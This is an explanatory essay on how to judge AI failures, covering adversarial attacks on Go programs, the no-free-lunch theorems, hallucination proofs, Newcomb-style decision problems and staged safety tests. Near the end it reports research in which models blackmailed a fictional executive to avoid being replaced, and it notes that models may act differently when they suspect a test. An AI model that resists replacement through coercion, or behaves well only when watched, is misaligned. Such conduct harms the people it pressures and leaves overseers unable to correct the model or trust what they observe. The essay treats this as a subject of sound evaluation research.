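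KataGo is still a strong player, and someone who plays normally against it will almost certainly lose. But the attack shows that a program with superhuman average results can be worse than a person in some positions.

### When an adversarial failure counts

A failure found by searching proves that a system can fail, but not that it usually does, because a determined search will find a failure in almost any system. (A related theorem is that every learner fails somewhere.) Estimating how often a system fails requires a random sample of the inputs it will receive in use. The failures that matter most are failures on items that are valid for people, failures that also occur in other systems, and failures that someone could exploit.

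An item is valid for people if informed people can agree on the answer and show why it is right. The item can still be hard, since specialists can check a question from Humanity's Last Exam that nobody else could answer. Validity has to be checked first, because an invalid item can look convincing in other ways. If the official answer is wrong, every good model will fail the question, and they will all seem to share a weakness.

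Once the item is known to be sound, testing it on other systems helps show how far the weakness extends. An attack that beats only one Go program may exploit an accident of that program's training, but if it beats several, the cause is probably something they share, such as learning mostly from games against themselves. A failure that doesn't transfer still counts against the system that failed, but it can't support a claim about AI in general.

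Whether someone could exploit a failure depends on the threat model: who might attack the system, what they can do and what they want. An input that almost never comes up by chance hardly matters if there are no attackers, but it can cause most of a system's failures if attackers know about it. Suppose a system fails on 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests. If 1 request in 1,000 comes from an attacker whose method works 56% of the time, attacks will cause 56 times as many failures as ordinary use.

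A threat model should reflect what attackers can realistically access. Training a new attacker against KataGo requires a copy of the program and a lot of computing power, which few opponents on a Go server would have. But any opponent may place stones wherever the rules allow, so once someone publishes a method that people can learn, using it takes almost no resources. The cyclic attack would be a serious problem for the operator of a Go server with cash prizes, but it matters to an amateur who uses KataGo to review their own games only when a similar ring happens to appear on the board.

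Some failures don't require an attacker. *BanglaMATH* points out that real problems rarely contain only the information needed to solve them. People who ask for help with a bill or a recipe will include irrelevant details without meaning to mislead anyone. To find out how much this matters, an evaluator would have to collect such requests from real users and count the errors, because a test with misleading details in every problem can't show how often users include them.

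## What the no-free-lunch theorems do and do not excuse

According to the no-free-lunch theorems, every AI system that learns from data does badly on some tasks, and if all logically possible tasks count equally, no such system is better than any other. Because some failures are therefore unavoidable, the theorems seem to excuse any failed test.

### Equal on average

In these theorems, a learner is any rule that takes some labeled examples and predicts the labels of other inputs. The target function gives the correct label for every input. David Wolpert published the first of the theorems in the 1990s. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, states the result for any two learners A and B and any set of examples d:

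E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B)

Φ is a learner's error on inputs outside the training set d. Inputs in d are excluded because the learner could memorize their labels. E is the average over all target functions that fit the examples in d, with each function counted as equally likely.

Suppose there are three inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, which makes 2³ = 8 possible target functions. A learner has seen the first two inputs, and both had the label 1. Two target functions still fit:

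| Target function | A learner that guesses 1 | A learner that guesses 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | right | wrong |
| 1, 1, 0 | wrong | right |

Either guess is right for exactly one of the two remaining target functions, so every learner has an average error of 1/2, whichever labels it saw. With more inputs, half of the remaining target functions give any particular unseen input the label 1 and half give it 0. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves a version for any number of labels, also by counting.

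Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, show that all learners have the same distribution of scores across possible histories, not just the same average. In one example, someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time whether it will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible ways of predicting. Each way gets all three days right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three histories, and none right in one history.

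In one example, Wolpert compares cross-validation, which tries several learners on data held back from training and picks the one with the lowest error, with anti-cross-validation, which picks the one with the highest. Averaged over all target functions, the two methods do equally well on unseen inputs. Choosing a model by its benchmark score is much like cross-validation, so it too depends on an assumption about which tasks are likely. Wolpert notes that scientists rarely debate this assumption, although it justifies contests with hidden test data.

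Averaging uniformly over all target functions is itself a strong assumption. It treats them all as equally likely, so a learner that has seen a million 1s and no 0s has no reason to expect another 1. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the theorem's critics object that its conclusion, that no learner can learn, comes from assuming a world where learning is impossible.

### A task to defeat any given learner

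In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) distinguishes no-free-lunch theorems that depend on how tasks are weighted from "absolute" ones that don't. In the absolute version, every learner fails on some task where another learner succeeds.

The proof builds the task out of the learner. In Belot's simplest setting, a predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and guesses each bit before it appears. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes. To defeat it, an environment can run the predictor at every step and output the opposite of its guess. For example, a predictor might guess whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie:

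| Bits so far | Predictor's guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The predictor is wrong every time. But the sequence just alternates, so a predictor that guesses the opposite of the last bit will get everything right from the second bit on. In general, if a program can run the predictor, a program can also produce the sequence that defeats it, and another predictor can use that program to get every bit right. (Decision theory has its own problems that respond to how an agent reasons, and philosophers dispute whether they are fair.)

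Belot also proves that some predictors are strictly better than others. A combined predictor can follow the majority predictor above until it makes a mistake, switch to the alternating predictor until that makes a mistake, and so on. If either one would eventually stop making mistakes on a sequence, so will the combination. It therefore succeeds wherever the majority predictor does, and on the alternating sequence as well. Every predictor can be improved in this way, so none is best, but that does not make them all equally good.

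### Intelligence as a weighted sum

If equal weights make all learners equal, a measure of general ability needs unequal ones. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed giving more weight to simpler tasks. They define the intelligence of an agent, meaning any system that acts and receives rewards, as

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(m)) V(m)

The sum runs over every environment m that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. An environment could be a coin-guessing game or chess. V(m) is the agent's expected total reward in m, between 0 and 1. K(m) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so the weight 2^(−K(m)) halves with each extra bit. Nobody can compute K exactly, so this definition is not a usable test.

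Ordinary tests rely on the same preference for simplicity. In an IQ test question that gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and 58 for the fifth. The answer 58 is wrong only if the test-taker should prefer the simpler rule.

By Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, the chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence. It earns high rewards in one fairly complex environment but fails in many simple ones, so a basic trial-and-error learner outranks it. In reply to the no-free-lunch objection, Legg and Hutter say that Wolpert's theorem doesn't apply because their measure doesn't weight all environments equally.

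But the length of a program depends on its language, which in the theory is a reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two machines. That hardly matters for many purposes, but here K is in an exponent, so 10 extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could change how agents rank, but expected the effect to be small for simple machines and highly intelligent agents.

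Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how large the effect can be. For any environment, one can build a reference machine that produces it from the one-bit program "1", which gives it a weight of 1/2, and that requires every other environment's program to start with a long string of zeros. With 11 zeros, all the other environments together weigh less than 1/1,000. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue scores almost 1/2, close to the maximum, and a versatile agent that always loses at chess scores less than 0.001.

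*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) went further by studying AIXI, an idealized agent that weights environments by 2^(−K(m)) and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI does. Leike and Hutter built a machine that gives great weight to the threat that AIXI will never receive any reward again if it departs from a certain policy. An AIXI with this machine obeys as long as the policy promises more than a tiny reward, so it never finds out whether the threat is real. If the policy is foolish, AIXI behaves foolishly too. This behavior scores close to the maximum when the measure uses the rigged machine, but can score close to the minimum when it uses a different one. Leike and Hutter called the measure, which Hutter had co-invented, "entirely subjective".

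One could try to rule out such machines by requiring a short translator to and from some ordinary machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) replies that someone would still have to choose the ordinary machine. That is correct, so mathematics alone can't supply the weights. But a tester who used Hibbard's machine would have to explain why chess deserves half of the total weight, and being able to build the machine doesn't explain that.

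Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with arithmetic, and setting a minimum program length so that a few environments don't dominate. Hibbard's reason, which is open to dispute, was that numbers describe much of the physical world.

### An excuse with a missing premise

These results suggest an argument that would excuse any system:

1. Every system fails some tasks.
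2. The choice of tasks decides how systems rank.
3. So no failure counts against a system.

The diagonal construction supports the first step for learners, and Hibbard's machine supports the second, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. Every bridge collapses under some load, and the choice of loads can decide which of two bridges ranks higher, yet a road bridge that collapses under ordinary traffic is a bad road bridge. The argument also needs the premise that no weighting of tasks is better justified than any other.

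None of the theorems establishes the premise that no weighting of tasks is better than another. Wolpert's theorem describes what follows if the weighting is uniform. Belot's shows that certain tasks exist, but not that anyone will encounter them. Hibbard, and Leike and Hutter, show that strange weightings are possible, but not that they are as reasonable as ordinary ones. If the premise were true, a system's successes would count for as little as its failures, so its defenders could not cite those successes.

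Most claims about a system are already limited to certain tasks. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. The software's failures in those environments don't count against the claim that it drives well, but a crash at an ordinary junction does.

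Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, distinguish learning problems that defeat a learner from individual test inputs that a trained model gets wrong. The theorems concern the first, while most tests measure the second. The theorems therefore give no reason why a model that has learned arithmetic should subtract five small kiwis from a total that should include them.

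Accepting the missing premise would not excuse every failure. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, no weighting of the tasks can put the weaker system ahead. The majority predictor's failure on the alternating sequence counts against it because the combined predictor succeeds, in Belot's sense, on that sequence and on every sequence where the majority predictor succeeds.

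### What real tasks have in common

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real tasks do not resemble a uniform sample of possible tasks. Almost all possible datasets are patternless. Fewer than 1 in 500,000 strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. Real datasets are much more compressible. The team used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, and rejected with very high confidence the hypothesis that the labels of the image sets they tested were random.

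They also found that neural networks favor simple patterns, even on kinds of data they weren't designed for. In one experiment, they turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into small images, with one pixel for each column, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks performed well, although neighboring pixels had no special connection. In another, they measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas became more complex. Untrained GPT-2 models, whose parameters were random, also produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than chance would. So the preference comes partly from the networks' design.

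This evidence is limited because simplicity depends on a choice of language here too, and because people tend to collect and publish datasets in which they expect to find a pattern. But the evidence is more than enough to reject the uniform weighting.

If real tasks tend to be simple, and networks are biased toward simple solutions, a failure on a simple task is harder to excuse. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers do a limited amount of computation per input, which prevents them from carrying out many simple algorithms. The Tower of Hanoi has very short rules and a short recursive solution, so giving simple tasks more weight would not excuse the models that collapsed at eight disks.

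A skeptic can still ask why tasks should stay simple. Past success doesn't settle this, because relying on it assumes that the future will resemble the past. David Hume raised this problem about all such reasoning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that a learner doesn't need an assumption about the whole world. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and an explicit set of assumptions about what the target might be, which statisticians call a model. Relative to a model, mathematicians can prove that some methods are better than others, and that cross-validation is more sensible than its opposite.

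The assumptions need their own defense, which will rest on further assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't claim to have solved Hume's problem. But their approach replaces the question of whether nature as a whole is regular, which nobody can check, with more manageable ones. A hospital, for example, can check whether this year's patients describe their symptoms the way last year's did.

Wolpert doesn't read the theorems as an excuse either. He writes that "in no sense" do they advocate a uniform distribution. On his account, a learner's performance depends on how well it is aligned with P(f), the probability of meeting each target function f. Average performance is then a weighted sum:

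average performance = Σ P(f) × (performance on f)

This has the same form as Legg and Hutter's measure, but the weights describe the problems a learner will face and need not favor simplicity.

Wolpert adds that pointing out that real problems are not uniformly distributed isn't enough. The learners again perform equally well when averaged over all possible choices of P(f), so a learner's defenders have to argue for a particular kind of P(f). Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this second average treats all choices of P(f) as equally likely, which repeats the unjustified assumption one level up. They seem right that Wolpert hasn't shown all learners to be equal before any evidence comes in. But both sides accept that no learner is best at everything, so a claim that one learner is better needs an assumption about the tasks.

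That applies to claims of general ability too. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "general learning" has meaning only relative to a distribution of tasks. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) want evaluators to stop relying on abstract intelligence tests such as ARC and to measure how broadly and reliably a model performs across many tasks. This would tell users more about what a model can do for them, but someone still has to decide which tasks to include and how much each counts.

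### Does a language model have to hallucinate?

The theorems can also make a system look worse than it is. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that every language model will hallucinate and calls this "an innate limitation" in its subtitle. A 2025 survey, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, repeats that description and concludes that developers should aim to reduce hallucinations rather than eliminate them.

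Xu and colleagues first define a ground truth, a function f that gives the one correct output for every possible input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, however long its training, it gets at least one input wrong. They then list all the models in some set, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and list all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The correct answer to s₀ is defined as something other than what h₀ says, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than what h₁ says, and so on down the diagonal of the table:

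| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | **yes** | no | no |
| h₁ | no | **no** | yes |
| h₂ | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Ground truth f | no | yes | no |

Every model in the list gets at least one answer wrong. A second construction makes the correct answer for each input differ from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, so every model is wrong about infinitely many inputs.

This proof takes the environment that outputs the opposite of a predictor's guess and applies it to question answering. The only fact about language models it uses is that a computer can run them, so it applies equally to a pocket calculator, a search engine or a database of verified facts, and to people if a program could simulate their answers. It therefore can't show that language models have a special defect, or explain why one model invents more references than another.

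The ground truth in the proof is also very different from the subjects people ask about. Its answers are correct only because they differ from the models' answers, while the boiling point of water doesn't depend on what a chatbot says. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which presents a similar proof as a fundamental limit, acknowledges that the argument needs a truth defined outside the set of models. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) describes a "nemesis" query for each model. Such a query shows as little about how often a model errs as a test made up entirely of that model's failures, such as one filtered with an adversary model. The obvious program for computing such a ground truth has to contain the model it defeats, so a weighting that favors simplicity would give that ground truth almost no weight unless a much shorter program could also compute it.

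The word "hallucination" is also misleading here. People normally use it for a plausible but false statement. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything hallucinates whenever the ground truth is something else.

Xu and colleagues' theorem refutes one claim, that some computable model could learn to answer every computable question correctly. They are right that models will hallucinate "if used as general problem solvers", if that means answering every such question. For ordinary use, the important question is how often a model is wrong about the things people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that inevitable errors can still be extremely rare. A result by Kalai and Vempala, which Xu and colleagues cite, is better evidence about language models. It gives a minimum rate of hallucination for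 models whose probabilities are well calibrated, and so connects the errors to how developers train such models.

### Stating and defending the tasks

A tester who says one system is better than another, or that a system usually fails, therefore has to state a task distribution, meaning which tasks the claim covers and how much each kind counts. The distribution might be the messages users send in a typical month for a health chatbot, or the problems in recent research papers for a mathematics model. The tester then has to defend the choice, for instance by comparing the test items with a sample of real requests.

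The defense doesn't have to establish every weight exactly. Suppose system A answers 90% of short questions and 60% of long ones correctly, while system B answers 70% and 80%. A scores higher overall whenever more than half of the questions are short. If usage records show that between 65% and 85% are short, A is better for those users, whatever the exact figure. If the range is instead 40% to 60%, the tester should report the two systems' scores on short and long questions separately and not name a winner.

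Once the distribution is settled, a random sample from it can support fairly strong conclusions. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that even if someone tests 100 million models on 20,000 examples and picks the best, there is a 99% chance that its error rate on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on those 20,000. This holds only if the new examples come from the same distribution.

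A tester can refute some claims without knowing how common each question is. If a company says that its system never gives a dangerous answer to a question about drug doses, one dangerous answer refutes the claim, as long as the question really is about drug doses and the answer really is dangerous.

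## Problems that reward or punish a way of reasoning

A decision theory is a rule for choosing an action, given an agent's beliefs and goals. For any decision theory, someone can design a problem in which its followers end up poor, just as someone can build a task to defeat any given learner. Decision theorists have therefore asked when losing at a constructed problem discredits a theory.

### Newcomb's problem

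The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if they expected the agent to one-box, or left it empty if they expected the agent to two-box.

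| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the action that will cause the best results. This means taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in them. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the action that is the best evidence of good results, which means taking one box. According to functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were deciding what its decision procedure outputs everywhere that procedure runs, including in a predictor's model of the agent. This also means taking one box.

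If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. One-boxers average more as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is only slightly better than chance.

### Fair problems

Defenders of CDT reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), agree that some problems do this. An agent that always picks the action that comes first in the alphabet will usually do badly, but it will get rich if a predictor gives a prize only to agents that choose alphabetically. That prize is no evidence that alphabetical order is a good way to choose.

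Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behavior in that problem. The alphabetical prize is unfair, because an agent that picked the same action for a different reason would get nothing. A prize for agents that would two-box in Newcomb's problem is also unfair, because it depends on behavior in another problem. They consider Newcomb's problem fair, since any agent that predictably takes one box gets the $1 million, whatever its reasons. The problem would be unfair if the predictor scanned people's brains for belief in CDT and withheld the money from believers.

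Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a difficulty with this definition. Suppose someone punishes every agent that takes the same action as a copy of one particular FDT agent. The outcome seems to depend only on behavior, but that FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent might win. A fairer comparison would require the CDT agent to act differently from a copy of itself, but they know of no general way to find the counterpart of a given problem. Tests filtered with an adversary model raise a similar problem. The grading depends only on the answers, but the test makers selected the items because one particular model failed them.

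Whether Newcomb's problem is fair may also depend on how the predictor works, which the usual story leaves out. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) argues that a predictor with today's technology could use statistical patterns in people's histories, and that people should then take both boxes. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate each person's thoughts. The person choosing might then be the simulation, and deciding to take one box would cause the predictor to fill it, so even causal decision theory (CDT) would favor taking one.

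The statistical predictor is a doubtful case under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition because the outcome can depend on a person's education as well as their behavior. If the predictor fills the box only for people who took certain courses at college, a one-boxer who took other courses gets nothing.

### Equal opportunity

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells proposes a stricter standard, using a problem called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer puts $1 million in the opaque one if the agent seems to have blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and usually gets $1 million, while green-eyed Green takes both and usually gets $1,000. Green could not have done better, but Blue, though richer, would have had another $1,000 each month by taking both boxes.

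In another problem, Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Agents who take it for free gain an average of $1,000, while agents who pay lose an average of $2,000. Both groups get the check equally often, so the difference in wealth reflects their choices. Wells argues that wealth is evidence of rationality only when the agents had an equal opportunity to succeed.

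| Problem | What determines who can win the large prize | Fair to Yudkowsky and Soares? | Equal opportunity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical prize | The agent's way of choosing | No | No |
| Bluecomb | Eye color | No | No |
| Newcomb's problem | A prediction of the agent's choice | Yes | No |
| Coin Toss | A fair coin | Yes | Yes |

The two standards differ on Newcomb's problem because one-boxers usually face a full box and two-boxers an empty one. Wells considers this an unequal opportunity, while Yudkowsky and Soares consider it a consequence of what the agents do.

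### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis, a two-boxer, reported that one-boxers had begun to taunt people like him with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Wells sets out the argument behind the taunt roughly as follows:

1. In Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT are richer on average than followers of CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT is right about what to do there and CDT is wrong.
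3. So EDT is right about Newcomb's problem and CDT is wrong.

The first premise follows from the description of the problem, but Wells rejects the second. Suppose the predictor scans people's brains and fills the box for those with a certain neural property, which one-boxers tend to have. Followers of EDT are then richer because they tend to have that property, just as Blue is richer because of eye color.

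Some people state the argument more simply by defining the rational choice as the one with the highest average return among those who make it. Wells objects that this definition begs the question because it restates EDT.

*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (Ahmed, 2019) challenges the idea that two-boxers lack the opportunity to get rich. In its example, Jones can press button M, or press button O for an extra $1,000. A chip detects a brain pattern that must occur before Jones can choose M. If the pattern occurs, an experimenter makes both buttons pay $1 million. The pattern does not occur, and Jones presses O and gets only $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones still had an opportunity to get $1 million, because Jones could have pressed M and could not have done so without getting the money.

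The argument relies on a disputed view of when an outsider's control takes away an opportunity. A critic can reply that Jones, whose brain never showed the pattern, could not have pressed M. If so, it is hard to see what choice Jones had to get right or wrong.

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Chloe mentions an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Fred saw $1 million in one box and took only that, leaving the $1,000 in the other. Erica saw that her large box was empty, so Fred ended up richer, but she agrees that he chose badly. She says the two of them can't be compared because they had different evidence. So even Erica accepts that riches are evidence of rationality only among people who face the same choice.

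Chloe answers that we should judge people by the wealth they create, not the wealth they end up with. Taking both boxes creates $1,000 more, whatever is in them. But equalizing opportunities this way is difficult. In another game, a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind whichever of two doors they expect the player not to choose. A player who always picks the black door averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by picking white in the same rounds. A player who always picks white would likewise have done better by picking black, so both choices fail Chloe's first version of the standard.

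Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, attributes the disagreement to what each side would vary in an experiment. If the experimenter varies the action and holds the prediction fixed, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If the experimenter varies the decision theory and lets the predictor examine each agent, those that one-box earn far more. Both results are correct, but the second evaluates a way of choosing rather than a single choice.

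However, Greene's distinction doesn't vindicate EDT. Followers of EDT succeed in the ordinary version, but when both boxes are transparent they take both, as followers of CDT do, and the predictor usually leaves the large box empty for them.

### A fair coin and a misleading light

Wells also tries to use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against EDT. That requires a problem in which everyone has an equal opportunity but followers of EDT end up poorer.

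Wells's example adds a predictor and a light to Coin Toss. After the coin toss determines what is in the box, the predictor predicts whether the agent will pay $3,000 for the box. If the box holds the check and the predictor expects the agent to take the box for free, the light goes on. If the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects the agent to pay, the light stays off. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses another coin to set the light. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking.

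Suppose the predictor is always right. If the light is on, an agent who pays for the box must have the check, because an invoice would have left the light off. An agent who takes it for free has only a two-thirds chance of having the check. These are the average results of each choice, given the light:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

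According to EDT, the agent should pay regardless of what the light shows. But paying never changes what is in the box, and before looking at the light, a follower of EDT would also rather take it for free. Knowing that the light would change their mind, they pay the $2,000 fee to avoid seeing it, then take the box for free. They lose $1,000 on average. Followers of CDT look at the light, take the box for free anyway and gain $1,000 on average. Since a fair coin determined what everyone got, Wells concludes that the poorer group chose irrationally.

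One objection is that followers of EDT would do equally well if they could commit in advance to taking the box for free. Wells replies that followers of CDT can't commit either, so the inability to commit doesn't explain why followers of CDT do better.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has found a decision problem in which followers of EDT do worse with the same opportunities. He identifies four possible decision problems in Wells's example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well in each. Weatherson (2024) explains the objection in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*. When the agents decide whether to pay the fee, each knows which theory they will follow later, so they have different evidence about their own future choices and aren't facing the same decision.

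Weatherson replies that this objection would also defeat the original argument. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT expects an empty box and a follower of EDT expects a full one. If such differences in belief make a comparison unfair, one-boxers can't cite their greater wealth as evidence against two-boxing. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the original argument, but it doesn't establish Wells's case against EDT, because both comparisons might be unfair.

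Weatherson offers a different game, in which the players have the same beliefs when their choices diverge. A player sees a fair coin land and announces Up or Down. A predictor who knows the player's strategy, but not the result of the toss, then guesses how the coin landed. The player earns these points:

| Coin and announcement | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
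| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should say Up. After tails, a follower of EDT says Down, because the predictor will have expected this and will guess tails, which earns the player 44 points. This strategy averages 42 points. Under a version of CDT that Gallow defends, the player says Up after tails too. The predictor then learns nothing from the announcement and guesses at random, so the player averages 127 points.

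Most of that lead comes from the 400 points, which the player can win only after heads, when both theories agree on what to do. If the 400 were 50, the follower of EDT would come out ahead, 42 to 39.5, even though the disputed choice would be the same. Weatherson therefore doesn't use the game to reject EDT. Earning more in one problem shows little about which theory is better, since for almost any two theories there are problems that favor each.

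### Agent Simulates Predictor

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor understands the agent very well. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent can simulate the predictor completely, while the predictor can reason only in general terms about the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent works out what the predictor has done, treats the contents of the boxes as settled and takes both. But the predictor expected this from such a powerful agent and left the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a weaker agent that couldn't run the simulation might have taken one box and received $1 million.

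*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal versions of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent and the predictor search for mathematical proofs about each other. When the agent has the stronger axioms and the predictor has more computing power, the agent proves that one-boxing leads to $1 million, and gets it. When these advantages are swapped, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A commenter points out that the losing agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it may have been right not to trust the prediction. On that view, the agent's extra computing power isn't the only reason it loses.

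The informal story doesn't say what the predictor would do with a powerful agent that takes one box, and whether the problem is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition depends on this. If the predictor would recognize that the agent takes one box and fill the box, the outcome depends on behavior, and losing counts against the agent. If the predictor assumes that every powerful agent takes both boxes, the outcome depends on computing power, as it depends on eye color in Bluecomb.

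Counting the simulation as part of the agent's behavior, to make the problem fair in either case, would mean that choosing alphabetically also counts as behavior. The definition would then no longer exclude the alphabetical prize.

Opportunities are unequal by Wells's standard, because powerful agents usually face an empty box. But two-boxers in Newcomb's problem usually face one too, so the standard doesn't capture what is new here, which is that the agent loses by working something out.

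A similar disadvantage can arise in bargaining. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a game in which a person and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person knows that the AI is good at predicting people, so they write 9. The AI foresees this and writes 1. The payments depend only on the two numbers, but the AI's skill at prediction lets the person claim $9 of the $10.

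### Problems that agents will meet

Some people care less about whether a problem is fair than about whether anyone will face it. In *Thoughts from a Two Boxer*, jaek (2019) says that people don't have to make decisions while someone simulates them accurately, and that he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A commenter called Vaniver describes it as "a profitable trade" to do worse in worlds that don't exist to do better in those that do.

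By this standard, we can ignore the alphabetical prize because nobody offers it. But unfairness is no reason to ignore a problem that agents often meet. jaek acknowledges that an AI's creators could run copies of it to predict what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein imagine programmers who can predict with 90% accuracy whether their AI will cooperate with them. People also face rough predictions, such as when employers hire only those they expect to work hard.

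*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a forum post, defends leaving unfair problems out of the comparison. It argues that for every prize reserved for followers of CDT, one can imagine an equal prize for followers of FDT, so the two cancel out. They cancel only if both prizes get equal weight, an assumption much like the uniform weighting in the no-free-lunch theorems.

*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* observes that people who spend time with academic philosophers will seem silly to them if they adopt functional decision theory (FDT). That is a reason not to adopt FDT in such company, but it isn't evidence that FDT's followers choose badly. How often agents will meet a problem therefore matters a great deal when deciding which method to use, while the problem's fairness matters more when judging from a loss whether the method is any good.

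### Grading the route to an answer

AI tests can resemble the alphabetical prize too. In SWE-bench's Pylint task, for example, a working repair fails if its helper function has the wrong name.

A test that grades how a system reaches an answer, rather than the answer itself, needs a reason why the method matters. Requiring a model to list every Tower of Hanoi move makes sense if the claim is that it can carry out a long procedure, but not if the claim is that it knows how to solve the puzzle. The way a system reaches an answer can also matter because it affects later answers, as with the ConceptARC rules that relied on the numbers assigned to the colors.

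Evaluators can check whether a problem rewards or punishes a way of reasoning by comparing two systems that reason differently but give equally good answers. If the systems' scores differ, evaluators should be able to say what the lower-scoring system would do worse outside the test, or why the claim is about the reasoning itself.

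## Failures in staged safety tests

A staged safety test puts a model in an invented situation where it could do something harmful, such as deceive an employer, and records what it does. These tests usually measure propensity, or what a system tends to do, while most of the tests described so far measure what a system can do. This difference changes how much a failure matters.

Suppose a model does something disastrous in 1 of every 10,000 situations of a certain kind. That error rate would be excellent on a mathematics exam, but a company that puts the model in a million of these situations should expect about 100 disasters. An evaluator who stages 100 such situations has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, so 100 clean runs are weak evidence of safety. One failure in a sound test, however, refutes the claim that the model never behaves that way.

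The model may also suspect that the situation is staged. In a test of honesty, it may then behave better than it would in real use, or play along with what looks like fiction. The result can therefore make the model look more or less honest than it is.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known staged failure comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI that could read an invented company's email and send messages without approval. Alex learned from the emails that an executive named Kyle was about to replace it and was having an affair. In the main version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) also told Alex to serve American interests, which conflicted with the company's new strategy.

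Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs. The rates for other models ranged from 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 15% for GPT-4o and zero for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic then removed the goal, the threat of replacement, or both:

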